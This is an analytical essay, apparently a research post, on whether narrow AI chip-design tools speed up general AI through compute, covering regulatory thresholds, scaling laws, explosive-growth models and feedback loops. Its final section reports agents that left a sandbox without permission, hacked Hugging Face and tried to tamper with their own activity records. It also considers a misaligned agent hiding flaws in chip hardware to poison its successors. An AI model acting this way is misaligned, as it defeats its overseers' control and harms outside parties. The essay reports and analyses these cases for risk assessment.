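None of these rules stops an owner from moving compute from narrow work to general models. A developer that crosses a threshold must produce documents, manage risks and report incidents, but may then continue training. California's heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

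The thresholds also miss capable models. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is 6 × parameters × tokens. Ricursive Intelligence trained Ripple on 12 trillion tokens, so the first stage of training took about

6 × 65 billion × 12 trillion ≈ 4.7 × 10²⁴ operations

That is less than half the European threshold and about a twentieth of the American ones, although later stages of training would add to the total. An owner could train any number of models of this size, or spend all its compute on running them, without reaching any of these thresholds. A threshold counted in operations allows the same amount of computation when chips improve, unlike a limit on the number of chips, but better algorithms can get more capability from that computation.

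European law comes closest to separating narrow from general AI. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can either generate language or turn text into images or video. It makes an exception for models that are good at only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech. Providers of general-purpose models have to document them and publish a summary of the training data, but the distinction doesn't limit how much compute an owner can use for either narrow or general models.

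The revoked American order would have revealed more about who had large clusters. It covered machines in a single data centre that together could perform 10²⁰ operations a second. About 7,900 of Google's TPU 8t chips could reach that at their peak 4-bit speed, so one closely linked group of 9,600 would have been covered. An owner could have stayed under the limit by dividing its chips between two sites, with some loss of speed. Such reports would also have described a cluster's capacity but included little about its use.

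The proposed cloud rule had other gaps. It covered only foreign customers of American providers, so a company that owned its chips would have had nothing to report. A customer could also have split its work between several providers so that none of them saw a large training run.

Export controls are the strictest existing limits, but they mostly restrict who can buy advanced chips. In one exception, the US Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that companies may need a licence if they know that a customer from China or certain other countries will train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A general model for civilian use wouldn't trigger that rule. Controls on sales also don't cover chips that a buyer already has. High-Flyer, for example, bought the A100s for Fire-Flyer 2 in 2021, before the United States began restricting exports of such chips to China.

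### Checking what a cluster is running

Any cap or earmark needs some way to check that owners obey it, and even counting their chips is hard. In January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, claimed that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s that it couldn't admit to because of export controls. ThePrint reports that he offered no evidence and that DeepSeek didn't respond to questions about it. Outsiders had no reliable way to check his claim.

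If an inspector does know how many chips an owner has, simple arithmetic sets a limit on what they can have done. Suppose a customer rents 4,000 chips for 30 days, each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training uses 40% of that capacity. The total is

4,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 4 × 10²⁴ operations

So the customer is unlikely to have trained a model above the European threshold on those chips alone. Cloud providers already have these figures for billing and can supply them without looking at the customer's data.

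Inspectors need more access to find out what the operations were for. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a record of the model's parameters during training, and that the chips' owner keep a full account of each training run, including the data. Inspectors would read the records from a sample of chips and repeat short stretches of the training to check whether the results match. A record that fits none of the declared runs would be a sign that the owner is hiding something.

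Inspectors could examine a random sample of chips instead of every chip. If a share f of the chips has done undeclared work, and each of those chips holds a record of it, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of k chips is 1 − (1 − f)^k. If an owner has used 1% of its chips for a secret run, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Large training runs are easier to catch than small ones because they use more chips.

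The method depends on chips that keep accurate records, owners who can't tamper with those chips, and inspectors who know where all the chips are. No law requires any of this. Companies would also be reluctant to let outsiders see their training data and parameters, which are among their most valuable secrets. Hardware that physically restricts what a cluster can do would require less inspection, but it also has weaknesses.

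Even a perfect record of the chips' arithmetic during training wouldn't be enough to determine whether the model was narrow. An inspector would have to look at the data or test the finished model on a wide range of tasks. The declared purpose is a poor guide. Ricursive Intelligence, for example, built a language model for chip design and was then able to release a variant for general use.

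## How much general capability extra compute buys

Premise 5 is that extra compute makes general models more capable. Few researchers doubt this, but the size of the effect matters a lot. On current trends, 10% more compute brings a few weeks of progress, and the documented gains from narrow design tools are probably well below 10%.

### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text, and researchers call its average error the loss. The loss falls in a regular way as training runs grow. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) described the pattern with a formula that Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, still treat as the basic model:

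loss = floor + a ÷ N^α + b ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The floor is error that no amount of training removes, and researchers estimate the other constants from past training runs. Since training takes about 6 × N × D operations, a developer with 10% more compute might use 5% more parameters and 5% more text.

If N and D grow together, the part of the loss above the floor falls roughly as a power of compute. Suppose, for illustration, that it is proportional to compute^−0.15. Each doubling of compute then removes about 10% of what remains of it, while a 10% increase in compute removes only about 1.4%.

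Users care about what a model can do, which loss measures only indirectly. Cunningham and colleagues therefore use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmark tests into one score. They estimate that a model gains about 6.5 points each time its training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.72), or

points gained = 6.5 × ln(1 + gain)

Doubling compute then adds 4.5 points, and a 10% increase adds about 0.6. Epoch AI, which runs the index, scores OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 in its *Data Insights*. The relationship has held over many orders of magnitude of compute, but little public data exists on the training compute of models released since 2024.

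### Where developers spend their compute

Developers use compute for experiments, for the final training runs that produce the models they release, and for running finished models. Experiments here include small trial runs, generating training data, and training models that are never released.

Final training runs take a small share of companies' research and development (R&D) spending on compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' R&D compute spending with the estimated cost of training their released models.

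| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

These shares are rough. The OpenAI figures come from documents that investors saw in September 2024, so they include a projection for the rest of the year. MiniMax's share depends heavily on the cost of one video model, which Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million. They also measured spending instead of operations. Final runs keep chips busier than experiments do, so they probably make up a larger share of operations than of spending.

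OpenAI spent another $1.8 billion on running models for users in 2024, according to Epoch AI, so final training runs made up about 7% of the total. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that by 2025 OpenAI was dividing its compute about evenly between R&D and running models. Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, out of about $9.7 billion in total expenses, but Epoch AI doesn't separate final runs from experiments in that figure.

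The boundary between research and running models is also becoming less clear. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading AI company will use 35% of its compute for experiments, 20% for generating training data, and about 20% for training runs.

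A developer with extra compute would probably spread it over all three uses, so total compute is a reasonable measure of the gain. In 2024, an extra 10% of compute would have been worth $680 million to OpenAI, enough to more than double its final runs, which cost about $500 million. But OpenAI could already have doubled those runs by cutting its experiments, and it chose not to, presumably because it thought another dollar spent on experiments was worth at least as much.

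Compute for running models also adds to capability. Figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite imply that when AI does research work, running it with 10% more compute helps about as much as using a model that scores 0.3 to 0.6 points higher on the ECI. They warn that this estimate is out of date and combines two separate studies.

### Turning a gain into time

Compute is growing so fast that a percentage gain is easier to judge as time. If compute multiplies by g every year, it multiplies by g^t in t years. A gain of x is equivalent to the growth over a period t for which g^t = 1 + x, which gives

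years gained = ln(1 + x) ÷ ln(g)

Epoch AI estimates that the total capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, 10% more compute is equivalent to ln(1.1) ÷ ln(3.3) years of growth, or about 29 days. Epoch's figures from November 2026 show slower recent growth, 2.6-fold in a year, which makes each percentage gain equivalent to more time.

Algorithms improve too, so a developer can get the same performance from less compute. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues) cites an estimate that the compute needed to train a model to a given performance has fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012, a threefold annual improvement in efficiency. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If physical compute grows 3.3-fold a year, effective compute grows by 3.3 × 3, or about 9.9-fold.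 At that faster rate, the same gain in chips is equivalent to a shorter period of progress.

| Extra compute | Compute grows 3.3-fold a year | Compute grows 2.6-fold a year | Compute grows 3.3-fold and algorithms improve threefold | Gain in ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 days | 4 days | 1.6 days | 0.06 |
| 10% | 29 days | 36 days | 15 days | 0.6 |
| 100% | 7 months | 9 months | 3.6 months | 4.5 |

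The ECI column uses the 6.5-point estimate, but the index's recent pace gives nearly the same result. According to Longterm Wiki, the index has risen about 15.5 points a year since the start of 2024, so 15 days of progress equals about 0.6 points.

The conversion rests on several assumptions:

- Growth continues at the stated rate.
- The extra compute is available immediately.
- All of it goes to general models.
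- Algorithms improve at the same rate with or without it.

The third assumption probably overstates the design tool's effect. In the example that introduced the five premises, a 10% better chip added only 2% to the compute of general models, which would equal about six days of growth.

The rate of algorithmic progress is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 3-fold to 10-fold a year, depending on the method and the stages of development included. At a 10-fold rate, 10% more compute would be worth only 10 days of combined progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) combines growth of about 4.5-fold a year in the compute used for frontier training runs with two threefold annual improvements, one from training algorithms and one from techniques applied after the main training. Together these exceed 30-fold a year, so 10% more compute would be worth about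 9 days.

Slower growth in compute would have the opposite effect. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute has been growing about 4-fold a year, while the world's stock grows about 3-fold. OpenAI can sustain 4-fold growth only while its share of the total keeps rising. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, so it can't keep growing at recent rates for long unless the whole economy grows faster.

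If spending stopped growing, most growth in compute would eventually come from better chips, which have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. A 10% gain in cost-effectiveness would then equal more than four months of progress at that rate. Design tools could therefore become much more important after the construction boom than during it.

### Lasting gains and shared gains

A one-off gain in compute moves the growth curve forward by a fixed time. If compute jumps by 10% today and then keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, it stays 29 days ahead of where it would have been. A lasting rise in the growth rate widens the lead every year. If a tool raised annual growth from 3.3-fold to 3.63-fold, compute would be 29 days ahead after one year and almost five months ahead after five.

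A chip-design tool produces a lasting rise in the growth rate of chip speed only if its advantage increases from one generation to the next. Suppose a placement tool makes every generation 5% faster than it would have been with engineers' layouts. Chip speed is then always 5% higher, but it grows at the same rate as before.

AlphaChip's reported reduction in wire length nearly doubled between the TPU v5e and Trillium. But wires can only get so short, and a tool that works on one part of a design will eventually run out of improvements. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar limit in software, where a routine that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can at most double in speed.

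The effect also depends on who has the gain. If only one developer gets 10% more compute, it moves 29 days ahead of its rivals in compute. If every developer gets 10% more, nobody gains a lead, but all of them reach each level of capability sooner. The second case is more likely when the improved chip is for sale. Google's TPUs fall between the two cases because Google supplies them to some of its competitors. A shared gain gives governments and safety researchers slightly less time to prepare, while a private gain mainly affects which company reaches a given level of capability first.

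### What a one-year lead would take

Nobody knows how long a lead must be to be decisive. Chinese models have been seven months behind the American frontier on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and this hasn't settled the competition. A year is therefore a reasonable threshold, though perhaps a low one.

With 3.3-fold annual growth in compute, a developer one year ahead has 3.3 times as much as its rival. Matching that lead through smaller gains would take about 13 successive gains of 10%, or 120 of 1%, with the rival getting none of them. The documented gains are tiny compared with a one-year lead. The most favourable estimate for AlphaChip was about 1.5% more speed, equivalent to four or five days of compute growth, and the 1% that AlphaEvolve saved on Gemini's training time is equivalent to about three days.

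A developer with 3.3 times a rival's compute and the same algorithms would be only about six months ahead in capability. Over the next year, the rival would increase its compute 3.3-fold and improve its algorithms about threefold, so matching today the capability it will have in a year would take about 9.9 times its current compute.

Leading developers already differ widely in compute. Epoch's median estimates for December 2025 give OpenAI the equivalent of 1.74 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, Anthropic 1.19 million and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, 0.62 million. OpenAI therefore had about 2.8 times as much compute as SpaceXAI, a lead equivalent to more than 10 months of growth.

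SpaceXAI's Grok 4 had the largest known training run on a list from Epoch AI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A company with less total compute can still carry out a very large run by concentrating its chips on that run. How a company divides its compute can therefore affect a particular model far more than a 10% change in the total.

A design tool would need to find much bigger improvements to create a lead of this size. In Dally's breakdown of Nvidia's progress, the move to shorter number formats between the H100 and the B200 doubled performance. A doubling that only one company had would equal seven months of growth in compute, or 3.6 months of combined progress. No narrow tool has been shown to produce a doubling, and the company would also have to install enough of the new chips before its rivals copied the idea.

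### Whether data or ideas are scarcer than compute

All these estimates would be too high if something other than compute, such as the supply of training text, limited progress. A developer that has run out of text can still add parameters, but the term b ÷ D^β in the scaling formula stops shrinking, so each further increase in compute improves the model less.

Developers can partly get around a shortage of training data by using compute to generate more. Better algorithms can also extract more from each token, and Cunningham and colleagues cite research suggesting that most algorithmic progress has come from this. Generated data is most useful where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and much of programming. Extra compute may therefore improve these skills more than skills that are hard to grade, so a rise in benchmark scores could overstate the gain in general capability.

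Another possible bottleneck is the supply of researchers and good ideas. GPT-5 seems to support this objection because its final training run used less compute than that of GPT-4.5, an earlier OpenAI model. But Epoch AI explains that OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model because scaling those methods up to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and compute, and it faced pressure from competitors.

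But the comparison leaves out the compute used for experiments. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so Epoch thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop overall. Post-training also uses a lot of compute, especially for reinforcement learning. GPT-5 is good evidence that the size of the final run is a poor measure of progress, but not that compute has stopped mattering.

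Companies' budgets roughly show how much compute matters to research compared with people. If a company minimises its costs, each input's share of spending, expressed as a fraction, approximates the percentage by which output rises when that input grows by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If compute accounted for the rest, 10% more compute would raise total research effort by 6–7%.

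They also assume, very roughly, that research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have each tripled every year. If that relationship holds, 6–7% more effort eventually makes algorithms 6–7% more efficient. The original 10% then becomes about 17% more effective compute. That is equal to 25 days of combined progress instead of 15, or about one ECI point instead of 0.6. The effect would be smaller if experiments needed more researchers to run them. Attempts to measure how easily compute can replace researchers have been inconclusive.

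Compute may also determine how much a developer gains from a new idea. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that algorithms for the main stage of training improved about 1.5-fold a year at small scale but 2.5-fold at the frontier. Some methods apparently save a larger share of the compute when the model is bigger. Part of the apparent progress in algorithms would then depend on having enough chips to use them, and the usual split between compute and algorithms would understate compute's contribution. But the gap is between small models and the largest ones, so a 10% increase in compute would capture very little of it.

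Ideas spread between companies, which helps those with fewer chips, but Epoch AI doubts that borrowed ideas can make up for a tenfold gap in compute. Even a company that understood a rival's new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train its own model, and the rival would keep advancing meanwhile. MiniMax and Z.ai could learn from the leaders, yet they still spent most of their R&D compute on work other than final training runs.

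## Whether the gain feeds back into further gains

So far the gain has moved in one direction, from the design tool to a better chip, to more compute, and then to more capable general models. This becomes a feedback loop if the extra compute or the better models also improve the next chip design. Repeated gains could add up to far more than the few days or weeks of progress the first one was worth.

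### Channels and loops

Suppose that a fraction g of any gain comes back after one trip round the loop. If a tool adds 1% to compute and g is 0.1, the extra compute leads to a further 0.1% in the next generation of chips, then 0.01%, and so on. As long as g is below 1,

total gain = first gain ÷ (1 − g)

In a one-way channel, g is zero and the original 1% gain stays at 1%. The total rises to 1.11% when g is 0.1, 2% when it is 0.5, and 10% when it is 0.9. If g reaches 1, each round is as large as the one before and the total has no limit.

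A feedback loop doesn't by itself imply runaway growth. Chip design has had a weak one for decades, since engineers design new chips with software that runs on older ones.

### What a fixed tool would need

A fixed tool is one that nobody rewrites or replaces. The only way it can benefit from better chips is by running, or training, on more compute. For that to produce a noticeable loop, four things must be true:

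- The tool's owner gives it some of the new compute.
- The extra compute makes its designs better.
- Those designs make a noticeably better chip.
- Room for improvement remains in the next generation.

The owner can easily meet the first condition, but the second is doubtful for layout. AlphaChip used 21,507 CPU-hours on one design, which is less than a day's work for 1,000 CPUs. A chip company can already afford that, so cheaper compute removes no real obstacle. The Cadence program did well with fewer than 3 CPU-hours, so the method seems to matter much more than the amount of computing.

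Extra compute also lets a tool try more layouts and keep the best, but the benefit shrinks quickly. If the quality of random layouts followed a bell curve, the best of 1,000 would be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 2,000 about 3.4. So g is probably close to zero for a fixed layout tool.

### Why a general model closes the loop more easily

A general model gets better when its developer trains it with more compute. It can help with many parts of chip design, including architecture, RTL code, verification and layout. When one step stops improving, engineers can move the model to whichever step now slows the project most. They can also run more copies of it, or ask it to write better specialised tools.

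AlphaEvolve is a small example of this feedback loop in software. Gemini's code edits shortened its own training, and AlphaEvolve got better results when it used better language models.

A narrow tool can be one step in such a loop without becoming general. If a general model rewrites a placement program every year, the program still only places circuit blocks. But its layouts improve the chips, better chips make it possible to train a better general model, and that model writes a better placement program. The loop depends on the general model's ability to improve the program.

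### Forethought's three loops

Forethought separates three feedback loops by the kind of work AI takes over. Its estimates of the chance of acceleration assume that AI already does all of that work and that regulation or other human obstacles don't interfere. Acceleration here means that each step in capability, such as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, takes less time than the last.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that it sustains acceleration alone | Possible growth in effective compute |
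|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research on algorithms, data and other software | About 3 months to train a new model | About 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | Research and design at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Many months to adapt factories and make new chips | About 65% | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | Building and running chip factories | Years to build a factory | About 80% | 10⁵-fold with energy captured on Earth |

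A tool like AlphaChip does only a small part of the work in the chip-technology loop. The loop also includes manufacturing research at TSMC and at ASML, which develops the machines that print circuit patterns on wafers. Forethought says that a factory can often start making a new chip design without delay, while an improved printing machine has to be built and installed first. Design is therefore one of the faster parts of the loop, although the wait for working chips is still long.

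Forethought expects AI to take over software research before it takes over chip technology research. Hardware experts often pass on their knowledge in person, so developers have less data to train AI on. The tasks are also more varied, and many experiments have to happen in the physical world. These are good reasons to expect chip technology as a whole to lag, but they apply less to layout, where a program can score the result.

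The loops can also work together. Forethought estimates the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology combined, and about 90% for all three loops.

### Where the 65% comes from

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) bases its estimates on r, the number of times research output doubles when total input doubles. Progress accelerates when r is above 1. Suppose 200 units of input produce 20 units of output, and a tenth of the output goes back in as new input. The input then grows by 2 units, or 1%. If r is 1, output has doubled to 40 by the time input has doubled to 400, so input still grows by 1%. If r is 2, output has doubled twice, to 80, and input grows by 2%.

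For chip technology, Forethought reaches its estimate in five steps.

1. Past data suggests an r of about 5, counting everything that goes into hardware research.
2. AI can take over only the thinking, which Forethought assumes is 60% of the input. That lowers r to about 3.
3. Better chips allow developers to train more capable models as well as run more copies. This might double r, to about 6.
4. Researchers use up the easier ideas first, which might bring r down to about 4.
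5. Some experts think that current chip technology is approaching fundamental limits, so Forethought lowers r again, but still expects it to be comfortably above 1.

Only the first step is estimated from data. The others are judgements in round numbers, and Forethought calls the piece a rough research note. An r near 4 would make acceleration look almost certain, so a probability of only 65% implies serious doubt that the historical figure will apply.

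Physical limits are one reason to doubt that gains will keep leading to further gains. Forethought thinks current chip technology could improve about 100-fold, which is fewer than seven doublings. A millionfold improvement would require technology that doesn't exist yet and would approach Landauer's limit, the least energy that physics allows for ordinary irreversible computing.

### When growth becomes explosive

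Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, put these loops into a model of the whole economy. Growth is explosive in their sense when the growth rate itself keeps rising, which happens if

f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1 − α)β_A) > 1

The symbols have the following meanings:

- f_Y is the share of tasks that AI performs in producing goods and services.
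- f_S, f_H and f_A are the shares it performs in software research, hardware research and research on all other technology.
- β_S, β_H and β_A measure how quickly new ideas get harder to find in each of those three fields. A larger β means that progress gets harder faster.
- α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, such as machines and buildings, so 1 − α is the share that goes to workers.

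Each term is the strength of one loop, like g in the earlier example. In the first loop, an economy uses AI to produce more and spends some of the proceeds on more AI.

The hardware term depends on β_H, which Davidson and colleagues set at 0.2. At that value, hardware research has mildly diminishing returns. Each time chips double in performance, researchers need 2^0.2, or about 1.15, times as much effort to keep the same pace. After a thousandfold improvement, they need about four times as much. Permanently doubling research effort eventually yields 1 ÷ 0.2, or five, doublings in hardware performance.

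Now suppose AI performs 20% of hardware research, and chips double in performance. The same number of chips can then do twice as much AI work. In the model, doubling the labour on a fifth of the tasks raises total research effort by a fifth of a doubling, and hardware eventually improves by

0.2 × 5 = 1 doubling

Each doubling is therefore just enough to produce the next, which puts the total exactly at the threshold. Any automation elsewhere in the economy pushes the total above it. In software research, β_S is about 1, so automating 20% of the tasks contributes only 0.2. This means automating one hardware task contributes about as much as automating five software tasks.

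Davidson and colleagues write in their column on the paper that automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth. For the condition to give 13%, its four terms must add up to about 7.7 times the automated share. Hardware contributes 5 of that 7.7, so the result depends mainly on hardware. They also write that automating a hardware task has about ten times the effect of automating a task in ordinary production. The condition with β_H = 0.2 gives five times, which fits the 13% threshold better, because a factor of ten would put the threshold below 10%.

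As a simple illustration, Davidson and colleagues run a simulation that assumes AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks everywhere else. The model reaches a singularity, a point at which output becomes infinite, within six years. An economy just above the threshold could take many decades to get there.

Forethought's estimate doesn't independently support this one. Its historical r of 5 equals 1/β_H, and its second step, which reduces r to 3, matches the hardware term with 60% automation (0.6 ÷ 0.2). Tom Davidson, who works at Forethought, also wrote the report that the historical figure comes from.

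### Whether the condition covers a design tool

A 20% threshold is harder to reach with better chip-design software than it first appears, because hardware research in the model covers much more than layout. The value of β_H comes from the whole history of Moore's law, the increase in the number of transistors on a chip. That history includes research on materials, printing machines and factory methods. If placing circuit blocks made up 2% of this research, a tool that fully automated it would contribute 0.02 ÷ 0.2, or 0.1, to the total.

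Even that is probably too generous. Returns in layout are likely to diminish faster than in hardware as a whole, because wires can only get so short.

A fixed tool is also a poor match for AI labour as Davidson and colleagues model it. They assume that more compute means more AI workers, who can always find further useful work. A second copy of a placement tool, given the same circuit, mostly repeats the first one's work. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that two copies of the same blueprint are worth no more than one. A general model fits the assumption better because each copy can work on a different problem.

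The model also assumes that better AI hardware is useful in every sector. This is a reasonable simplification for data-centre accelerators, but a tool that improved only Bitcoin chips would add nothing to AI labour.

These points count more against a loop driven by a narrow tool than against one driven by general AI. A general model that automated a fifth of the research at chip designers, factories and equipment makers could plausibly reach the threshold if β_H stayed near 0.2.

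### Bottlenecks

Davidson and colleagues' baseline has no bottlenecks. It combines tasks with the standard Cobb–Douglas formula, in which more of one kind of work can always make up for a shortage of another. If AI performs 20% of the tasks, a hundredfold increase in AI labour multiplies output by 100^0.2, or about 2.5. A millionfold increase multiplies it by about 16, and output has no upper limit.

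In many projects, the work that people must still do limits how much AI can speed up the whole. If AI does the tasks that take up 20% of a project's time and people must do the rest, even infinitely fast AI would make the project only 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25, times as fast.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.: How Weak Links Tame the Growth Explosion* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) objects to forecasts of explosive growth. As Davidson and colleagues describe the objection, a huge supply of AI workers would make each additional one less valuable, because the tasks that only people can do would become bottlenecks. AI-driven growth would then trail off.

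Davidson and colleagues agree that such bottlenecks are important, but argue that growth can still become explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. In the example, the project's maximum speedup rises from 1.25 times to 2 times when AI does half the work, and to 10 times when it does 90%. The disagreement is therefore largely about how quickly automation spreads.

Jones and Tonetti's account seems closer to how companies design chips today. A chip isn't finished until every step is finished, and verification alone takes up most of the schedule. The reply could still hold for general models, which may learn to do more of the steps, but it doesn't hold for a feedback loop that relies on a fixed narrow tool, because such a tool never takes over new tasks.

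Trammell adds another kind of bottleneck. Growth models usually assume that more researchers can always speed up progress, however many there are already. But some steps have to wait for earlier ones, and a million AI researchers also need to avoid duplicating each other's work. He argues that the number who can usefully work at once depends on technology for dividing and coordinating research, such as accurate simulators. The outcome depends on how fast that technology improves:

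- If it keeps pace with the supply of AI researchers, the usual forecast of an explosion survives.
- If it improves more slowly than the supply but faster than the technology that the research is meant to improve, growth still explodes, but later.
- If it improves more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Trammell says researchers have barely studied which case applies. Hardware research looks especially prone to the problem, because engineers often need to test physical chips before they can plan the next step.

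### How fast the loop can go round

Growth models like Davidson and colleagues' usually treat feedback as continuous, but chips improve in steps. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) defines the generation time as the time one trip round the feedback loop takes. He proves that a stepwise loop can reach a singularity only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough for infinitely many trips to fit into a finite period. If the generation time has any minimum above zero, there is no singularity, however large the improvement on each trip.

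He illustrates this with a 1985 model by Ray Solomonoff. In the model, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, until computer speed becomes infinite after four years.

Suppose instead that making and installing new chips always takes at least six months. The doublings then take 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 years, so after four years computers are 16 times as fast as at the start. From then on, they improve fourfold a year. That is ordinary exponential growth, but still far faster than the roughly 30% a year at which AI chips have been getting more cost-effective.

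Growth could be faster than exponential without a singularity if each trip around the feedback loop brought a larger improvement than the last. Ord considers this the default form of super-exponential growth once we account for how long each trip takes. His result therefore makes a literal singularity in hardware very unlikely, but it doesn't rule out dangerously rapid improvement.

Solomonoff's example also leaves out the rising effort and investment that Moore's law has needed, as Ord notes. The example would be a particularly bad guide to the effects of a narrow tool. If AI made layout instantaneous but left every other step unchanged, the generation time would fall only by the time layout used to take.

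### Short spurts and uneven progress

Cunningham and colleagues model a loop in which AI improves the algorithms used to build the next AI. They distinguish the "narrow" capabilities that help with this work from the "broad" ones that matter to the wider economy. The same general model can have both, so their distinction differs from the one between narrow and general tools.

The feedback loop needs only narrow capabilities, so an AI could keep getting better at optimising code while improving more slowly at work that is harder to check or for which there is less data. Chip layout resembles the work that would benefit first, because software can measure the results. If so, rapid progress in chip design would be only weak evidence that general capability was accelerating too.

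Progress may also come in short spurts. Suppose training needs two processes, and AI helps to improve only one of them. Cunningham and colleagues give the example

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

where A is overall efficiency and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. If both start at 1, A is 0.5. When AI makes the second process 10 times as efficient, A rises to 0.91, so training becomes 1.8 times as efficient overall. At 100 times, the overall gain is 1.98, and it can never exceed 2. A loop that looked explosive at first would stall unless AI also began to improve the other process.

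### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues also make a rough estimate of whether the software loop is already strong enough to accelerate without growth in compute or human labour. In their model, this requires that

return to research × rise in research effort per ECI point × 6.5 > 1

The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort, which equals 1 if both triple each year. The 6.5 is an estimate of how ECI scores rise with compute. With a return of 1, the condition holds if each extra ECI point raises research effort by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

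The actual figure is based on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude's score had risen by 16 points since early 2025, when the evidence didn't clearly show any benefit from AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to 4^(1/16), or about 1.09, per point, a rise of about 9%, which is well short of the required 15%.

The 9% is probably too high as an average for the whole period, because Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gains. But the current figure could be higher than the average, because the benefit of each extra point has been growing. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining but could soon become so.

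Cunningham and colleagues hold compute fixed in this calculation and list hardware among the extensions they leave for later work, so their result can't show that a loop through chip design is too weak.

Combining the two models gives a rough idea of how the loops might add up. A figure of 9% against a required 15% gives the software loop a strength of about 0.6. Under Davidson and colleagues' condition, hardware would supply the missing 0.4 if AI performed 8% of hardware research (0.08 ÷ 0.2). This is only an indication, because the models rest on different assumptions, but it suggests that chip research could matter well before AI automates most of it.

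The software loop can also amplify the gain from a narrow tool that has no loop of its own. If the loop's strength is 0.6, an extra 1% of compute eventually becomes 2.5% more effective compute (1 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 2.5), as better models find better algorithms. This would take several generations of models, and the multiplier would be smaller if the engineers overstated their gains. A fixed tool that contributes only once could have a larger effect as general models get better at AI research.

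## What a narrow tool still protects against

Nobody could use a circuit-placement program to write a computer virus, and the program cannot lie to the engineers who run it. A general model might do either, so keeping a chip-design tool narrow seems to give some protection. The stronger conclusion, that it gives none at the system level, depends on premise 6, that an AI that designs chips adds to danger only through the compute its designs provide.

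### What narrowness limits

A tool this narrow is very unlikely to deceive people or pursue its own goals. AlphaChip produces positions for circuit components, has no information about the engineers who will read them, and cannot act outside the layout. Drexler argues that a system built for a bounded task would do the task worse if it also tried to gain resources or preserve itself. He adds that the organisations using such systems may pursue those goals eagerly. Google, for example, is trying to acquire more compute.

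A narrow tool can still produce results that look better than they are. AlphaChip's layout of BlackParrot, for example, had a better proxy cost than the human expert's but turned out worse. The tool was only improving the score its developers gave it, so this isn't dishonesty. Engineers can catch the problem by measuring the finished layout, which they do anyway before tape-out.

The range of possible errors is small too. A bad layout can make a chip slow or force the company to remake it. A fault that passed every check would be worse, because it could reach hundreds of thousands of machines, but it would still be a fault in a chip. Drexler also points out that a stable product with a specific purpose is easier to test thoroughly before release.

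A narrow tool can be directly misused only for its one task. Someone who stole a placement program could use it to arrange circuits. How much protection this limit gives depends on the task, since a program that only found security holes in software would be very useful to criminals.

General agents lack these limits, even when their developers give them a narrow job. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which OpenAI had about 1,200 agents work separately on cybersecurity tests. Agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their own activity.

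Those agents weren't designing chips, but a general agent with access to a company's chip files might also go beyond its task. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned AI systems, whose goals conflict with their developers', could "poison" the development of their successors. An agent that designed chips might do this by hiding a flaw in the hardware that later models run on. A placement program couldn't plan that, so premise 6 is false as stated.

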